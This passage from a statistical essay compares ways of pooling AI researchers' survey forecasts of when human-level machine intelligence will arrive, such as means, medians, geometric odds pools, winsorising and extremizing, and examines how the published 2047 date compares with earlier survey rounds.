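|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 20 years | 41 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 50 years | 1,310 years |
| 90% | 50 years | 100 years | about 457,000 years |

In every row, the mean is later than at least 85% of the answers. For the 50% date, the mean is 1,310 years, which would put the date in 3333, even though nobody in the group seems to have answered "never" for that probability. A single answer of a million years would be enough to produce most of that mean.

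The size of the mean for 90% suggests that four people answered "never", which the team coded as 100,000,000 years. Those four answers account for almost all of the mean. They add about 457,000 years to it, but would add only about 4,600 if the team had coded "never" as a million years. Grace and colleagues reported that their results were insensitive to this choice of number, which is true because they averaged probabilities. If they had averaged years, the choice would have determined the 90% date.

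The FAOL answers have the same problem at all three probabilities. The mean answers are about 508,000 years for a 10% chance, 784,000 for 50% and 1,010,000 for 90%, while the medians are 40, 70 and 100 years. If roughly half of the 774 FAOL respondents got this form of the question, each "never" adds about 258,000 years to the mean, so about two, three and four such answers would account for the three means.

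Adamczewski's code includes the arithmetic mean of years as an option, but he presents no forecast based on it. He says it would make any probability of the event "essentially infinitely many years away".

### Geometric averages of years

A geometric mean reduces the influence of huge numbers. To calculate it, we multiply the *n* answers together and take the *n*th root, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting back. For the five invented respondents it gives a 50% date of about 30 years:

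(5 × 10 × 20 × 60 × 400)^(1/5) ≈ 30

The 10% and 90% dates are 4.5 and 99 years away. That is a plausible forecast for the group, but the rule is still sensitive to extreme answers, including very early ones. The next table shows how the 50% date changes under each rule when one person changes her answer.

| Change | Mean of probabilities | Median | Arithmetic mean of years | Geometric mean of years |
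|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 20 | 99 | 30 |
| A expects one week, not 5 years | 20.2 | 20 | 98 | 10 |
| C expects 40 years, not 20 | 26.7 | 40 | 103 | 34 |
| E expects 4,000 years, not 400 | 22.1 | 20 | 819 | 47 |
| E answers "never" (100,000,000 years) | 22.2 | 20 | 20 million | 360 |

Only C's change moves the median, and it moves the median by the full amount. That is a weakness of having only five people. Among 1,714, the next person's answer would be so close to the median that one respondent could hardly move it.

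A few answers of "never" in a large group have little effect on the geometric mean. If the four people who answered "never" in the HLMI data had answered 50 years instead, the geometric mean for a 90% chance would be only about 6% lower. An answer of zero years would have a much larger effect, because it makes the whole product zero, however many other people answered.

Adamczewski considered the geometric mean of years but rejected it because of "numerical and conceptual issues" like those he met when averaging odds. He doesn't explain the issues with years further, but one likely problem is a fixed-years respondent who writes 0% in all three boxes. Any gamma curve that stays near zero for 40 years fits her answers almost perfectly, whether it reaches 50% after a thousand years or a billion. The fitting program's choice between such dates is therefore largely arbitrary, but it still affects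 the geometric mean. If 2% of all respondents answered like this, changing their dates from a thousand years to a billion would increase the combined number of years by about a third.

In the end, the median was the only way of combining years that Adamczewski was able to apply to the survey.

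## Pooling the odds geometrically

There are other ways to average the respondents' probabilities for a given year. The one that Adamczewski singles out as a prominent recommendation is the geometric mean of the odds. For *n* respondents, the combined odds *t* years after the survey are

*O*(*t*) = [ *F*₁(*t*)/(1 − *F*₁(*t*)) × … × *F*ₙ(*t*)/(1 − *F*ₙ(*t*)) ]^(1/*n*)

and the combined probability is

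*F*(*t*) = *O*(*t*) / (1 + *O*(*t*))

The method takes the ordinary mean of the logarithms of the odds. On this scale, 50% is zero, and the values fall or rise without limit as the probability approaches 0% or 100%.

*Aggregating forecasts*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, has an example that shows why the method uses odds. One person gives an 80% chance of rain and another gives 99%. Their odds are 4 to 1 and 99 to 1, and the geometric mean is 19.9 to 1, or 95.2%. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities instead gives 89.0% for rain and 4.5% for no rain, which don't add up to 100%. Rescaling them so that they do gives 95.2% again.

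### A tenfold difference in a small probability

Adamczewski illustrates the method with two pairs of forecasts.

| Forecasts | Odds | Geometric pool | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 1 to 99 and 1 to 9 | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 1 to 999 and 1 to 9 | 1.0% | 5.05% |

For the first pair, the product of the odds is 1/891. Its square root gives pooled odds of about 1 to 29.8, or a probability of about 1/30.8.

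The lower forecast is 1% in the first pair and 0.1% in the second. The arithmetic mean barely changes because the two are less than a percentage point apart, but the tenfold drop cuts the geometric pool by more than two thirds.

One person matters much less in a group of 1,714, but the two methods still differ. If the group's combined probability is near 50% and one respondent changes her answer from 1% to 0.1%, the geometric pool falls by about 0.03 percentage points, roughly 60 times as much as the arithmetic mean does.

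Whether this is an improvement depends on what the person who wrote 0.1% knows. Adamczewski finds the method's sensitivity appealing in theory, but advises using it only if we can take extreme forecasts at face value. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* starts from the same pair of 1% and 10% and argues against the method.

### The five invented respondents again

The geometric pool of the five invented curves reaches 50% after about 22.2 years, close to the mean curve's 21.4.

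| Respondent | Probability after 22.2 years | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95.4% | 20.7 |
| B | 78.5% | 3.66 |
| C | 53.7% | 1.16 |
| D | 22.6% | 0.292 |
| E | 3.8% | 0.039 |

The five odds multiply to almost exactly 1, and odds of 1 mean 50%. A's confidence and E's doubt nearly cancel out.

The two methods agree much less at the ends. The geometric pool reaches 10% after 4.3 years and 90% after 56, while the mean curve reaches them after 2.2 and 410. After 56 years, A's odds are above 2,000 to 1 and E's are about 1 to 10, so A's near-certainty outweighs E's doubt in the geometric pool. In the arithmetic mean, A can add at most 20 percentage points, however sure she is.

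Changing the most extreme answers shows how fragile the agreement on the 50% date is.

| Change | 50% date, mean curve | 50% date, geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 years | 22.2 years |
| A expects one week, not 5 years | 20.2 | 0.5 |
| E expects 4,000 years, not 400 | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| E's "never" counts as 1,000,000 years | 22.2 | 45 |
| E's "never" counts as 100,000,000 years | 22.2 | 61 |
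| E's "never" counts as 0% in every year | 22.2 | not reached |

In the second row, A alone raises the group's forecast to an even chance within about six months. By then her own odds are about 250 million to 1, enough to outweigh four people who all consider such an early date very unlikely.

If E's probability is exactly 0% in every year, her odds are zero, so the product is zero and the geometric pool stays at 0%, whatever the others think. The mean curve can't pass 80%, but it still crosses 50% near 22 years, and the median is still C's 20 years.

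Grace and colleagues replaced "never" with 100,000,000 years. That number hardly affects an arithmetic mean, but under geometric pooling, lowering it to a million would make this group's 50% date 16 years earlier.

### Zeros and ones in the survey

The real data contain many answers like E's "never". At least about 125 people gave HLMI a 0% chance by 2033, and just one of those answers, taken literally, would set the combined probability for that year to zero. An answer of 100% would set it to 100%, because its odds are infinite. If one respondent says 0% and another says 100%, the formula multiplies zero by infinity, which is undefined.

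The fitted curves have the same problem in years that nobody was asked about. Adamczewski reports that in nearly every year he might consider, many of the curves give probabilities indistinguishable from 0 or 1, so he could not apply the plain method to the survey.

Part of this comes from the way computers store numbers. The usual format is far more precise near zero than near one, so it can hold 10⁻¹⁸ but stores 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ as exactly 1. Someone might give HLMI an even chance within a year, with her remaining doubt halving every year after that. After 54 years, in 2077, her doubt would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the computer would round her probability up to 1. If a sceptic gave HLMI a 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ chance by that year, the computer would not round his probability down to 0. Their two answers should cancel out and give 50%, but the program would give 100%. Adamczewski describes this as an "unfair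 advantage" for high probabilities.

Better programming, such as storing the logarithm of the odds directly, could largely fix the rounding. But it would not help with the answers of people who typed 0% or 100%, which Adamczewski considers the more fundamental problem.

Fitting gamma curves doesn't solve it either. A gamma curve is never exactly zero after the survey date, so it turns a typed 0% into a very small positive number, but that number is largely arbitrary, as with the geometric mean of years. For example, if a respondent gives 0% for 10 years, 0% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years, gamma curves with shapes of 25 and 100 both match all three answers to within about 0.1 percentage points. For 2033, the first gives a probability of about 10⁻⁸ and the second about 10⁻²⁹.

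Both numbers count as zero in an arithmetic mean. In a geometric pool, if 50 of the 1,714 people had answered like her, switching from the first curve to the second would cut the combined odds for 2033 to about a quarter.

### Limiting the extreme probabilities

One way to handle the zeros is winsorising, which moves every value beyond a chosen lower or upper limit to that limit. With limits of 10% and 90%, a forecast of 0%, 2% or 9% counts as 10%, and a forecast of 97% counts as 90%. All the odds are then finite and above zero, so the geometric mean always exists.

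The result now depends on the limits. The next table shows the 50% date for the five invented respondents when E literally means "never".

| Limits | 50% date, geometric pool |
|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 21.2 years |
| 1% and 99% | 26.2 years |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 33.6 years |
| 0.01% and 99.99% | 41.4 years |
| None | not reached |

Each tenfold loosening of the limits adds five to eight years, and nothing in the answers indicates where to stop. Adamczewski calls the choice of limits highly subjective and says it massively affects the outcome, so he doesn't think the technique is suitable for a headline result.

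Some software sets the limits from the forecasts themselves. *Utilities for Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts* (Hickman and Jacobs, 2023) documents a package from the Forecasting Research Institute that replaces each 0% with a low percentile of the other forecasts, by default the 5th percentile of those above zero, and treats 100% symmetrically. This avoids a fixed limit, but someone still has to choose the percentile, and the rule can reverse the order of two forecasts. If the 5th percentile is 1%, a forecast of 0% becomes 1%, while a forecast of 0.1% stays at 0.1%. The rule also wouldn't help much with fitted curves, since the package would leave a tiny nonzero value such as 10⁻²⁹ unchanged.

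### The limits that reproduce the published curve

Adamczewski still found winsorising useful for exploring the data. He compared the survey's arithmetic mean with geometric pools winsorised at several limits, and found that for both HLMI and FAOL the mean roughly matches the pool with limits of about 10% and 90%. (He writes this limit as 1:10, although odds of exactly 1 to 10 would be 9.1%.) He calls the comparison very informal and charts it without listing the 50% years for the other limits. Readers can calculate those years with the code by tadamcz, which has settings for both the plain and the winsorised pool.

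We can roughly check this for the fixed-years group using the published percentiles. If we spread the answers evenly between the percentiles, the geometric pool with limits of 10% and 90% gives about 36% for 2043 and 51% for 2063. The arithmetic means of the same reconstructed answers are 38% and 51%, so the two methods nearly match here too.

With limits of 1% and 99%, the reconstruction gives 31% for 2043 and 54% for 2063. The curve becomes steeper, but its 50% date moves by only a year or two because extreme answers on the two sides largely offset each other around that date. Among the five invented respondents, no optimist was extreme enough to offset E's "never". The reconstruction can't show how many people answered exactly 0% or 100%, and those answers matter most as the limits loosen further.

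The geometric pool can't match the published mean curve at its ends. If every probability below 10% counts as 10% and every one above 90% counts as 90%, the pool starts at 10% on the day of the survey and can't rise above 90%. The published curve starts at zero and reaches 10% in 2027.

### Are limits of 10% and 90% too severe?

The fixed-probabilities form asks respondents for the years in which the chance will reach 10% and 90%. Adamczewski finds it odd to ask for those forecasts and then consider such probabilities too extreme to trust.

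The respondent who wrote 5, 20 and 50 years gives HLMI less than a 10% chance before 2028, but with the limits the pool would count her as giving exactly 10%. After 2073 it would count her as giving exactly 90%, however much time passed. On the fixed-years form, the median chance of HLMI within 10 years is 10%, so the limits would erase most differences among the lower half of those answers, treating 0% and 9% as the same.

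His comparison can also serve as an argument against the arithmetic mean, but only if the distinctions respondents made below 10% and above 90% carry information. If the mean behaves like a pool that ignores all of those distinctions, it discards a lot of what respondents wrote, though there are reasons to doubt that many of the distinctions are informative.

Some extreme answers are probably careless. Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much funding, computing progress or other inputs. They received many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that people had misunderstood the question. The HLMI question was different, but the same respondents answered both. Other zeros are probably small probabilities rounded down.

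Others may be sincere but overconfident, a possibility Adamczewski raises himself. His reanalysis is the subject of *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the comments, a reader named Dillon points out that at least a quarter of the experts are at 100% for automation by 2103, and doubts that they are really experts. Vasco, who wrote the post, agrees that they are overconfident. He recalls that some participants in a forecasting tournament on existential risk gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly zero. He argues that a zero might stand for a very low number, but that it would be strange for people to write 100% when they mean something like 90%.

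But the 100% in that comment comes partly from the curves. It is the upper quartile of the fitted probabilities for HLMI and FAOL together, rounded to a whole percentage. People with the fixed-probabilities form had no box for any probability above 90%. Someone who wrote 2.5, 10 and 25 years would be at about 99.98% by 2103 on a gamma curve, which rounds to 100%, even though she never claimed to be certain.

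An extreme probability in this data can be a considered judgement, a rounded guess, a misunderstanding or an extrapolation, and it is impossible to tell which from the number alone. The plain geometric pool gives all four enormous influence. Limits of 10% and 90% remove most of that influence, but they also erase differences of a factor of ten or more between considered judgements. Adamczewski's objection is persuasive for the answers people gave at 10% and 90%, but much weaker for the far ends of the curves, where nobody was asked anything.

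### Pooling densities instead of odds

A similar-sounding method, the logarithmic opinion pool, takes a geometric mean too. For a single yes-or-no event it is identical to geometric pooling of odds. For a forecast of a date, though, people often apply it to probability densities, which measure how much probability a curve assigns to each moment. The calculation multiplies the respondents' densities at each moment, takes the *n*th root, and rescales the result once so that the total over all dates is 100%:

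*f*(*t*) ∝ [ *f*₁(*t*) × … × *f*ₙ(*t*) ]^(1/*n*)

Geometric pooling of odds instead starts afresh for each year, comparing only "by this year" with "after this year".

The five invented respondents show that this isn't a technicality. Each of them believes in a constant yearly chance, so each density has the form

*f*ᵢ(*t*) = *r*ᵢ e^(−*r*ᵢ*t*), with *r*ᵢ = ln 2 / *m*ᵢ

The geometric mean of such densities is another curve of the same kind, and its rate is the average of the five rates. Its 50% date is therefore the harmonic mean of the five individual dates:

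5 / (1/5 + 1/10 + 1/20 + 1/60 + 1/400) ≈ 13.5 years

That is almost nine years earlier than the 22.2 years from pooling the odds. If E's date becomes 100,000,000 years, the density pool moves only to 13.6 years, while the odds pool moves to 61. E's density is then almost perfectly flat over the next few centuries, so the rescaling removes nearly all of its effect, but her odds for a given year still fully reflect how unlikely she thinks it is that HLMI will have arrived by then.

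## What theory and scored forecasts say about the pooling rules

The best rule for combining forecasts depends on what the combined forecast is for. Suppose two people have different clues about whether an event will happen. The chance is 50% before seeing either clue, and each clue is independently right 80% of the time. Both clues point to "yes", so each person gives 80%. Someone who saw both clues would multiply odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 and get 16 to 1, or 94%.

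94% is a better forecast of the event than 80%, but neither person believes it, and 80% accurately describes what they think.

The mean and median curves both summarise the respondents' answers accurately, as anyone can check today, so a reader who wants a description of those answers can choose whichever summary interests her. Scores on past questions and theorems about accuracy matter only to someone who wants to use the survey to predict when HLMI will arrive.

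### Averaging well-calibrated forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Both people in the example are calibrated, but their average isn't, because the event happens 94% of the time when the average is 80%. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and stays too far from 0% and 100%.

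Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the result to whole cumulative curves. Their short proof uses the height of each forecaster's curve on the date an event happens. Across many events, a calibrated forecaster's heights are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, because a tenth of the events should happen before her curve reaches 10%, another tenth between 10% and 20%, and so on. The height of the mean curve is the average of all the forecasters' heights. Unless those heights always move together, their average varies less than they do, so it falls near 50% too often. The mean curve therefore spreads its probability over too wide a range of dates.

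If the survey's respondents were calibrated, the 79-year gap between the mean curve's 20% and 80% dates (2031 and 2110) would be too wide. The theorem concerns the width of the forecast, so it gives no reason to think 2047 is too early or too late.

Real forecasters are often overconfident, which makes the extra width useful. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why averaging probabilities has worked well in practice. The many HLMI answers of exactly 0% suggest that at least some respondents were overconfident.

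Geometric pooling of odds has the same problem and also gives 80% in the example with two clues. Gneiting and Ranjan proved a similar result for a broad class of rules that convert probabilities to another scale, average them there and convert back. The class includes geometric pooling, which averages the logarithms of the odds. For continuous, steadily rising curves, no rule in this class with equal weights can always give the forecast that someone who knew all the individual forecasts ought to make, even if every forecaster has used her own information perfectly.

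One remedy is to push the pooled odds *O* away from even by raising them to a power *a* greater than 1:

*O*_new = *O*^*a*

Forecasters call this extremizing. With *a* = 2, the two people's pooled odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, which is correct. But if both had seen the same clue, the right power would be 1. For 1,714 people, the right power could be anything from 1, if they all share one clue, to 1,714, if each has an independent one. Nobody can tell from the answers alone how much information people share.

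Extremizing can't change a 50% date, because odds of 1 raised to any power are still 1. It moves the other dates closer to the 50% date. With *a* = 2.5, the new curve reaches 10% when the old one reaches 29%. Applied to the published mean curve, that would move the 10% date from 2027 to about 2035 and leave the 50% date at 2047.

Gneiting and Ranjan discuss, as another remedy, narrowing each person's curve around its own 50% date before averaging. In published applications to weather forecasts, the best factor by which to multiply the curve's width ranged from 0.65 (much narrower) to 1.03 (slightly wider). Meteorologists can estimate this factor from thousands of past days, but HLMI has no past outcomes from which to estimate it.

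### Averaging years instead of probabilities

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, compared averaging experts' probabilities with averaging their quantiles, which for HLMI are years. They proved that both methods give forecasts with the same expected value, and that averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. They tested both on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and averaging quantiles did better.

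The five invented respondents show why this is little help with HLMI. Their combined forecast has an expected wait of about 143 years under either rule. Averaging years cuts the standard deviation from 341 years to 143, as the theorem implies, but it also moves the 50% date from 21 years away to 99. Economists' forecasts of next year's growth usually lie within a few percentage points of each other, so the combined forecast can be narrowed with almost no change in its location. With HLMI, the expected wait depends almost entirely on the answers with the latest dates, so keeping it fixed has little value.

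There is also evidence against averaging quantiles. In *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) tested whether averaged quantiles were statistically accurate in 49 studies of expert judgment. He rejected the hypothesis of accuracy at the 5% level in 28 studies and at the 0.1% level in 15. If the averages had been accurate, we would expect about two or three rejections at the 5% level and probably none at the 0.1% level.

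The two findings are compatible because a narrower forecast helps when a group is too cautious and hurts when it is overconfident. Neither is a direct test of the median, which gives the same result whether it is taken over years or over probabilities.

### Merged periods and new evidence

Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, reviewed the theory of combining expert opinions into a consensus. Much of this theory starts from properties that a sensible rule should have. The linear pool (the ordinary mean of probabilities) and the logarithmic pool (a rescaled geometric mean) each lack a property that the other has.

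The linear pool is consistent when periods are merged. Suppose two people divide their probability for HLMI among three periods.

| | By 2035 | 2036 to 2047 | After 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| The other | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Linear pool | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Logarithmic pool | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% |

Both people give HLMI a 90% chance by 2047, and so does the linear pool. The logarithmic pool gives only 85%, although it would give 90% if the two had been asked only about 2047. Its result depends on how time is divided, which is also why pooling densities and pooling odds produced such different dates for the five invented respondents.

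The logarithmic pool gives the same forecast whether people update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are combined. Suppose one person gives HLMI by 2047 a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. An AI system then passes a test that AI had an 80% chance of passing by now if HLMI is coming by 2047, and a 20% chance otherwise. Both people's odds should rise by a factor of four, and the pooled odds then rise by the same factor.

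| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 63% | 55% |
| Logarithmic pool | 57% | 57% |

Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, call a pooling rule "externally Bayesian" if it gives the same result whether forecasts are updated on the same new evidence before or after they are pooled. Genest had already shown, in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, that under certain regularity conditions only the logarithmic pool has this property.

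The linear pool's inconsistency is less of a defect than it looks, because updating the pool gives more weight to the person who anticipated the evidence better, which seems reasonable. Before the test, the more optimistic person gave a 50% chance that it would be passed, and the other gave 26%. Averaging their updated forecasts with weights proportional to those chances gives exactly 63%. The logarithmic pool keeps the weights fixed.

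Genest's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on how strongly the evidence supports each possibility, and AI researchers are known to disagree about this. For a forecast of a date, the theorem supports pooling densities, not pooling the odds separately for each year. Two people who agree on how likely a piece of evidence would be for each possible date of HLMI can still disagree on how much it favours "by 2047" over "later" if they spread their probability differently within those periods.

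AI Impacts sends out a new survey rather than updating the pooled forecast when something happens in AI. Consistency across periods is more useful here, since readers often subtract one date's probability from another's. The mean curve rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, and the 40-point difference is also the average probability that respondents gave to the years in between. With a median curve, the difference need not match the median answer for that period.

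### Scores on resolved questions

The best-known test favouring geometric pooling is by Satopää and colleagues (2014), who used about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, they took the geometric mean of the odds and extremized it by a factor fitted to the data. This had a better Brier score than the mean, the median, the logarithmic pool and a recalibrated linear pool, even though the forecasts violated the method's statistical assumptions. Without extremizing, the geometric mean of the odds still beat the mean and the median.

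The best factor lay between 1.16 and 3.92. A pooled forecast of 70% would rise to 73% with the lowest factor in that range and to 97% with the highest.

A larger but more informal comparison uses 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The table gives the Brier score and the log score, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to what happened. Lower is better for both. Forecasters on Metaculus can revise their answers, so the table lists each rule twice, once with extra weight on recent forecasts and once with equal weights.

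| Rule | Brier, recent weighted more | Log, recent weighted more | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| The same, extremized by 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.131 | 0.430 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric mean of odds beats the arithmetic mean in all four columns, but not by much. With equal weights, the difference in Brier score is about what you would gain by raising a forecast from 63% to 64% for something that does happen. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helps about twice as much as changing the rule. On 330 later questions, when the site's users had become better calibrated, the gap between the two rules shrank to 0.004.

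Extremizing hardly changes the Brier score here but makes the log score clearly worse, because the log score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. An extremizing factor that works for one group of forecasters evidently doesn't work for every other group.

The rules also differ less when nobody gives an extreme probability. Seaver (1978) had 11 groups of four people answer 100 general-knowledge questions and found that the two means performed about equally well. The individual probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, a range in which the two means usually give similar results.

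The geometric mean can be wrong in particular cases even if it scores well on average. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who knows nothing about a subject, is inclined to trust the experts, and can't tell which of two to believe. If each is equally likely to be right, her probability should be the arithmetic mean of theirs. The choice of mean can change her decision. Suppose she can take $10 for certain or a gamble that pays $500, and the experts put the chance of winning at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth about $25 using the arithmetic mean but only $5 using the geometric mean.

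### From Metaculus questions to HLMI

The results from Metaculus and the geopolitical questions apply poorly to HLMI, mainly because AI researchers share more of their information than those forecasters did. Extremizing works when people hold different pieces of information, as in the example with two clues. Someone forecasting an election, for instance, may have read a poll that the others missed. AI researchers have mostly seen the same published results, and much of their disagreement about HLMI probably comes from how they interpret them. Extremizing their average would then count the same evidence many times.

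The Metaculus calculation also covers only whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so it contains none of the zeros or ones that made geometric pooling fail in the survey. It is in effect a test of the winsorised version with limits of 1% and 99%, and it doesn't show how to treat the respondents who typed 0%.

Regular users of a forecasting site can learn from how their forecasts turn out, and they can revise an answer as the date approaches. The HLMI respondents answered once, within the same two weeks, about an event decades away, and few of them had thought hard about it. Their extreme answers are therefore less likely than those of regular forecasters to reflect special knowledge, which weakens the main argument for a rule that gives such answers more influence.

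No pooling rule can correct an error that most respondents share, and the wording of the question may well cause such an error. The form of the survey question alone moves the average 50% date by 17 years, whereas all the forecasters in the scored comparisons answered the same question in the same form.

The arrival of HLMI won't show which rule is better either, because a worse rule can easily come closer on a single event. The survey's narrow tasks would provide a better test. Levermore scored only the median forecasts for 32 of them, but someone could apply each rule to the same individual answers and compare the results. With so few tasks, though, a difference as small as the one on Metaculus would be indistinguishable from chance.

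### Different rules for different purposes

The Forecasting Research Institute faces similar choices with the panel of 339 AI experts it surveys every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) use several pooling rules in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, depending on what they want to show.

Most of the panel's headline results are the median expert's forecast. When experts divide 100% among several scenarios, the reported results are averages, because medians may not add up to 100%. For example, if three people answer 70/20/10, 10/70/20 and 20/10/70, the median for each scenario is 20%, for a total of 60%. The panel's average forecast is a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

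Murphy and colleagues show the whole range of possible outcomes with a "pooled distribution", which combines each expert's uncertainty with the disagreement between experts. They describe it as the outcomes predicted by the average expert, which matches the reading of the survey's mean curve as the view of a randomly chosen respondent. On many questions the experts give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Turning those three numbers into a full distribution requires assuming its shape, as fitting the survey's gamma curves does.

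Across the panel's questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variation comes from individual experts' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. The rough estimate for the survey's fixed-years group puts disagreement at about two fifths of the variance for HLMI by 2043. The shares aren't strictly comparable, since most of the panel's questions ask for quantities. But the panel's experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explain their reasoning in writing, and they still disagree about as much, so more time would probably not have brought the HLMI respondents much closer together.

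Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean, and the scored forecasts give little reason to raise it. The median does better than the mean in the Metaculus scores, but only by 0.001 to 0.004 on the Brier score, which is far too little to justify changing the survey's method.

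## Comparing 2047 with the dates from other survey years

Reports on the survey often quote both the forecast date and how far it has moved. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe 2047 as a 13-year shift from a survey conducted a year earlier. Such a shift shows a change of opinion only if AI Impacts asked the same kind of people the same question in both surveys, and cleaned and combined their answers in the same way.

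AI Impacts has kept the question almost unchanged, but other surveys have worded it differently. In their 2019 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of their data as not directly comparable.

The 2012–13 poll in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* fits the series even less well, because it asked different people about a less demanding milestone and reported the median respondent's date, which was 2040. Placing it before the 2016 round would make it look as if researchers had become two decades more sceptical in between.

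### The dates from 2016, 2022 and 2023

Grace and colleagues give these dates for HLMI, all from gamma curves and the ordinary mean:

| Round | Answers | 10% year | 50% year | Wait until 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 37 years |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 24 years |

The 259 answers for 2016 include any that cleaning later removed.

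The 2022 row is inconsistent, because 37 years after 2022 is 2059, not 2060. AI Impacts first published the date as 2059, in August 2022, based on a wait of 36.6 years. Grace and her co-authors print 2060 in their table and 37 years in their text, without explaining the difference. Someone may have counted the 37 years from 2023, or a second round of cleaning may have changed the figure enough to round differently. If 2059 is right, the date moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the wait fell by about 13 years because another year had passed.

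The 50% date would not have stayed still even if nobody had changed their mind. Each year without HLMI rules out some of the early dates, and the remaining probability has to be scaled up to 100%. If *F* is the old curve and *s* years have passed, the new curve is

*G*(*t*) = (*F*(*t*) − *F*(*s*)) / (1 − *F*(*s*))

If HLMI has not arrived by year *s*, its updated probability reaches 50% in the year *t* when *F*(*t*) = ½ + ½*F*(*s*), where *F* is the earlier survey's curve. The 2016 curve gave HLMI roughly a 7% chance of arriving within six years, so if opinions had not changed, the 2022 date would have been the year in which the 2016 curve reached 53.5%, or about 2065. The published date of 2060 is about five years earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the correction for HLMI not having arrived is only about a year.

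Sampling error could explain the small change between the first two rounds. Scaling the bootstrap band to the 259 and 461 answers in those rounds gives an error of at least five years either way on the difference between their dates. The error on the difference between the 2022 and 2023 surveys' dates is three to four years, far less than the 12- or 13-year change.

The 10% dates are harder to compare. The 2023 survey's 10% date was two years later than the 2016 survey's, although its 50% date was 14 years earlier. In the 2016 survey, the 10% date fell one year before the first year that the fixed-years group judged. In the 2023 survey, it fell six years before that group's first year, so it depended more on the shape of the gamma curves.

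The FAOL date rose from 2138 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022, then fell to 2116 in 2023. (Grace and colleagues' text gives the 2016 date as 2136.) The 2016 date is based on only 97 answers, so chance may account for much of the rise.

### What changed between 2022 and 2023

In 2022, AI Impacts invited only a random half of the NeurIPS and ICML authors, because it was sharing the addresses with another survey team. Using a random half makes a sample smaller but doesn't bias it. The four venues added in 2023 could have changed the date if their authors held different views from those at NeurIPS and ICML.

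The HLMI dates for respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and for those who had not were only about three months apart. The first group made up 58% of the sample, so leaving out the others would move the 2047 date by little more than a month. For FAOL the two groups were 6.3 years apart, which is still small compared with the 48-year fall in that date.

This check can't detect changes within a venue. The people who published at NeurIPS in 2022 may have differed from those who published there a year earlier, for instance in where they studied. Respondents educated in Asia gave dates 11 years earlier than the rest, so a rise of ten percentage points in their share would have moved the combined date about a year earlier. Even a rise from 0% to 100% would have moved it only about 11 years, less than the 13-year fall.

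Changing the code for "never" from the longest answer anyone else gave to 100,000,000 years made hardly any difference. If the longest answer in 2022 was only 1,000 years, someone who wrote "never" in all three boxes would have counted as giving HLMI a chance of just under 3% by 2060, instead of practically zero. Ten such people among 461 would have made the 2022 date about three weeks earlier.

The share of answers that the team dropped rose from 4.2% in 2022 (219 of 5,218 milestone questions) to 7.6% in 2023. Incomplete answers and falling probabilities were both roughly twice as common in 2023. This too could have made little difference to the date. If the respondents behind the extra 3.4% would have given HLMI a probability ten points above or below everyone else's, leaving them out would have moved the date by about four months.

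A chance difference in how many respondents got each form of the question couldn't explain the whole fall either. Grace and colleagues point out that even the fixed-years group, which gave the later dates, had a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the 37 years for both forms together in 2022.

### A test on the raw answers

Grace and her co-authors compared the fixed-probabilities group's 50% answers from the two rounds without needing to use the gamma distribution or pool the two forms.

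Comparing ordinary means would have been useless, because a single answer of a million years could account for most of the 1,310-year mean in 2023. One such respondent would change the mean far more than everyone else moving their date by a decade.

A trimmed mean avoids this by dropping a fixed share of the lowest and highest answers and averaging the rest. If we put *n* answers in order and drop *g* from each end, it is

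*x̄*ₜ = (*x*₍*g*+1₎ + … + *x*₍*n*−*g*₎) / (*n* − 2*g*)

The five invented respondents gave 50% dates that were 5, 10, 20, 60 and 400 years away. Trimming 20% from each end removes the 5 and the 400 and leaves a mean of 30 years, compared with an ordinary mean of 99. If the respondent who answered 400 years had instead answered 4,000 years or "never", the trimmed mean would still be 30.

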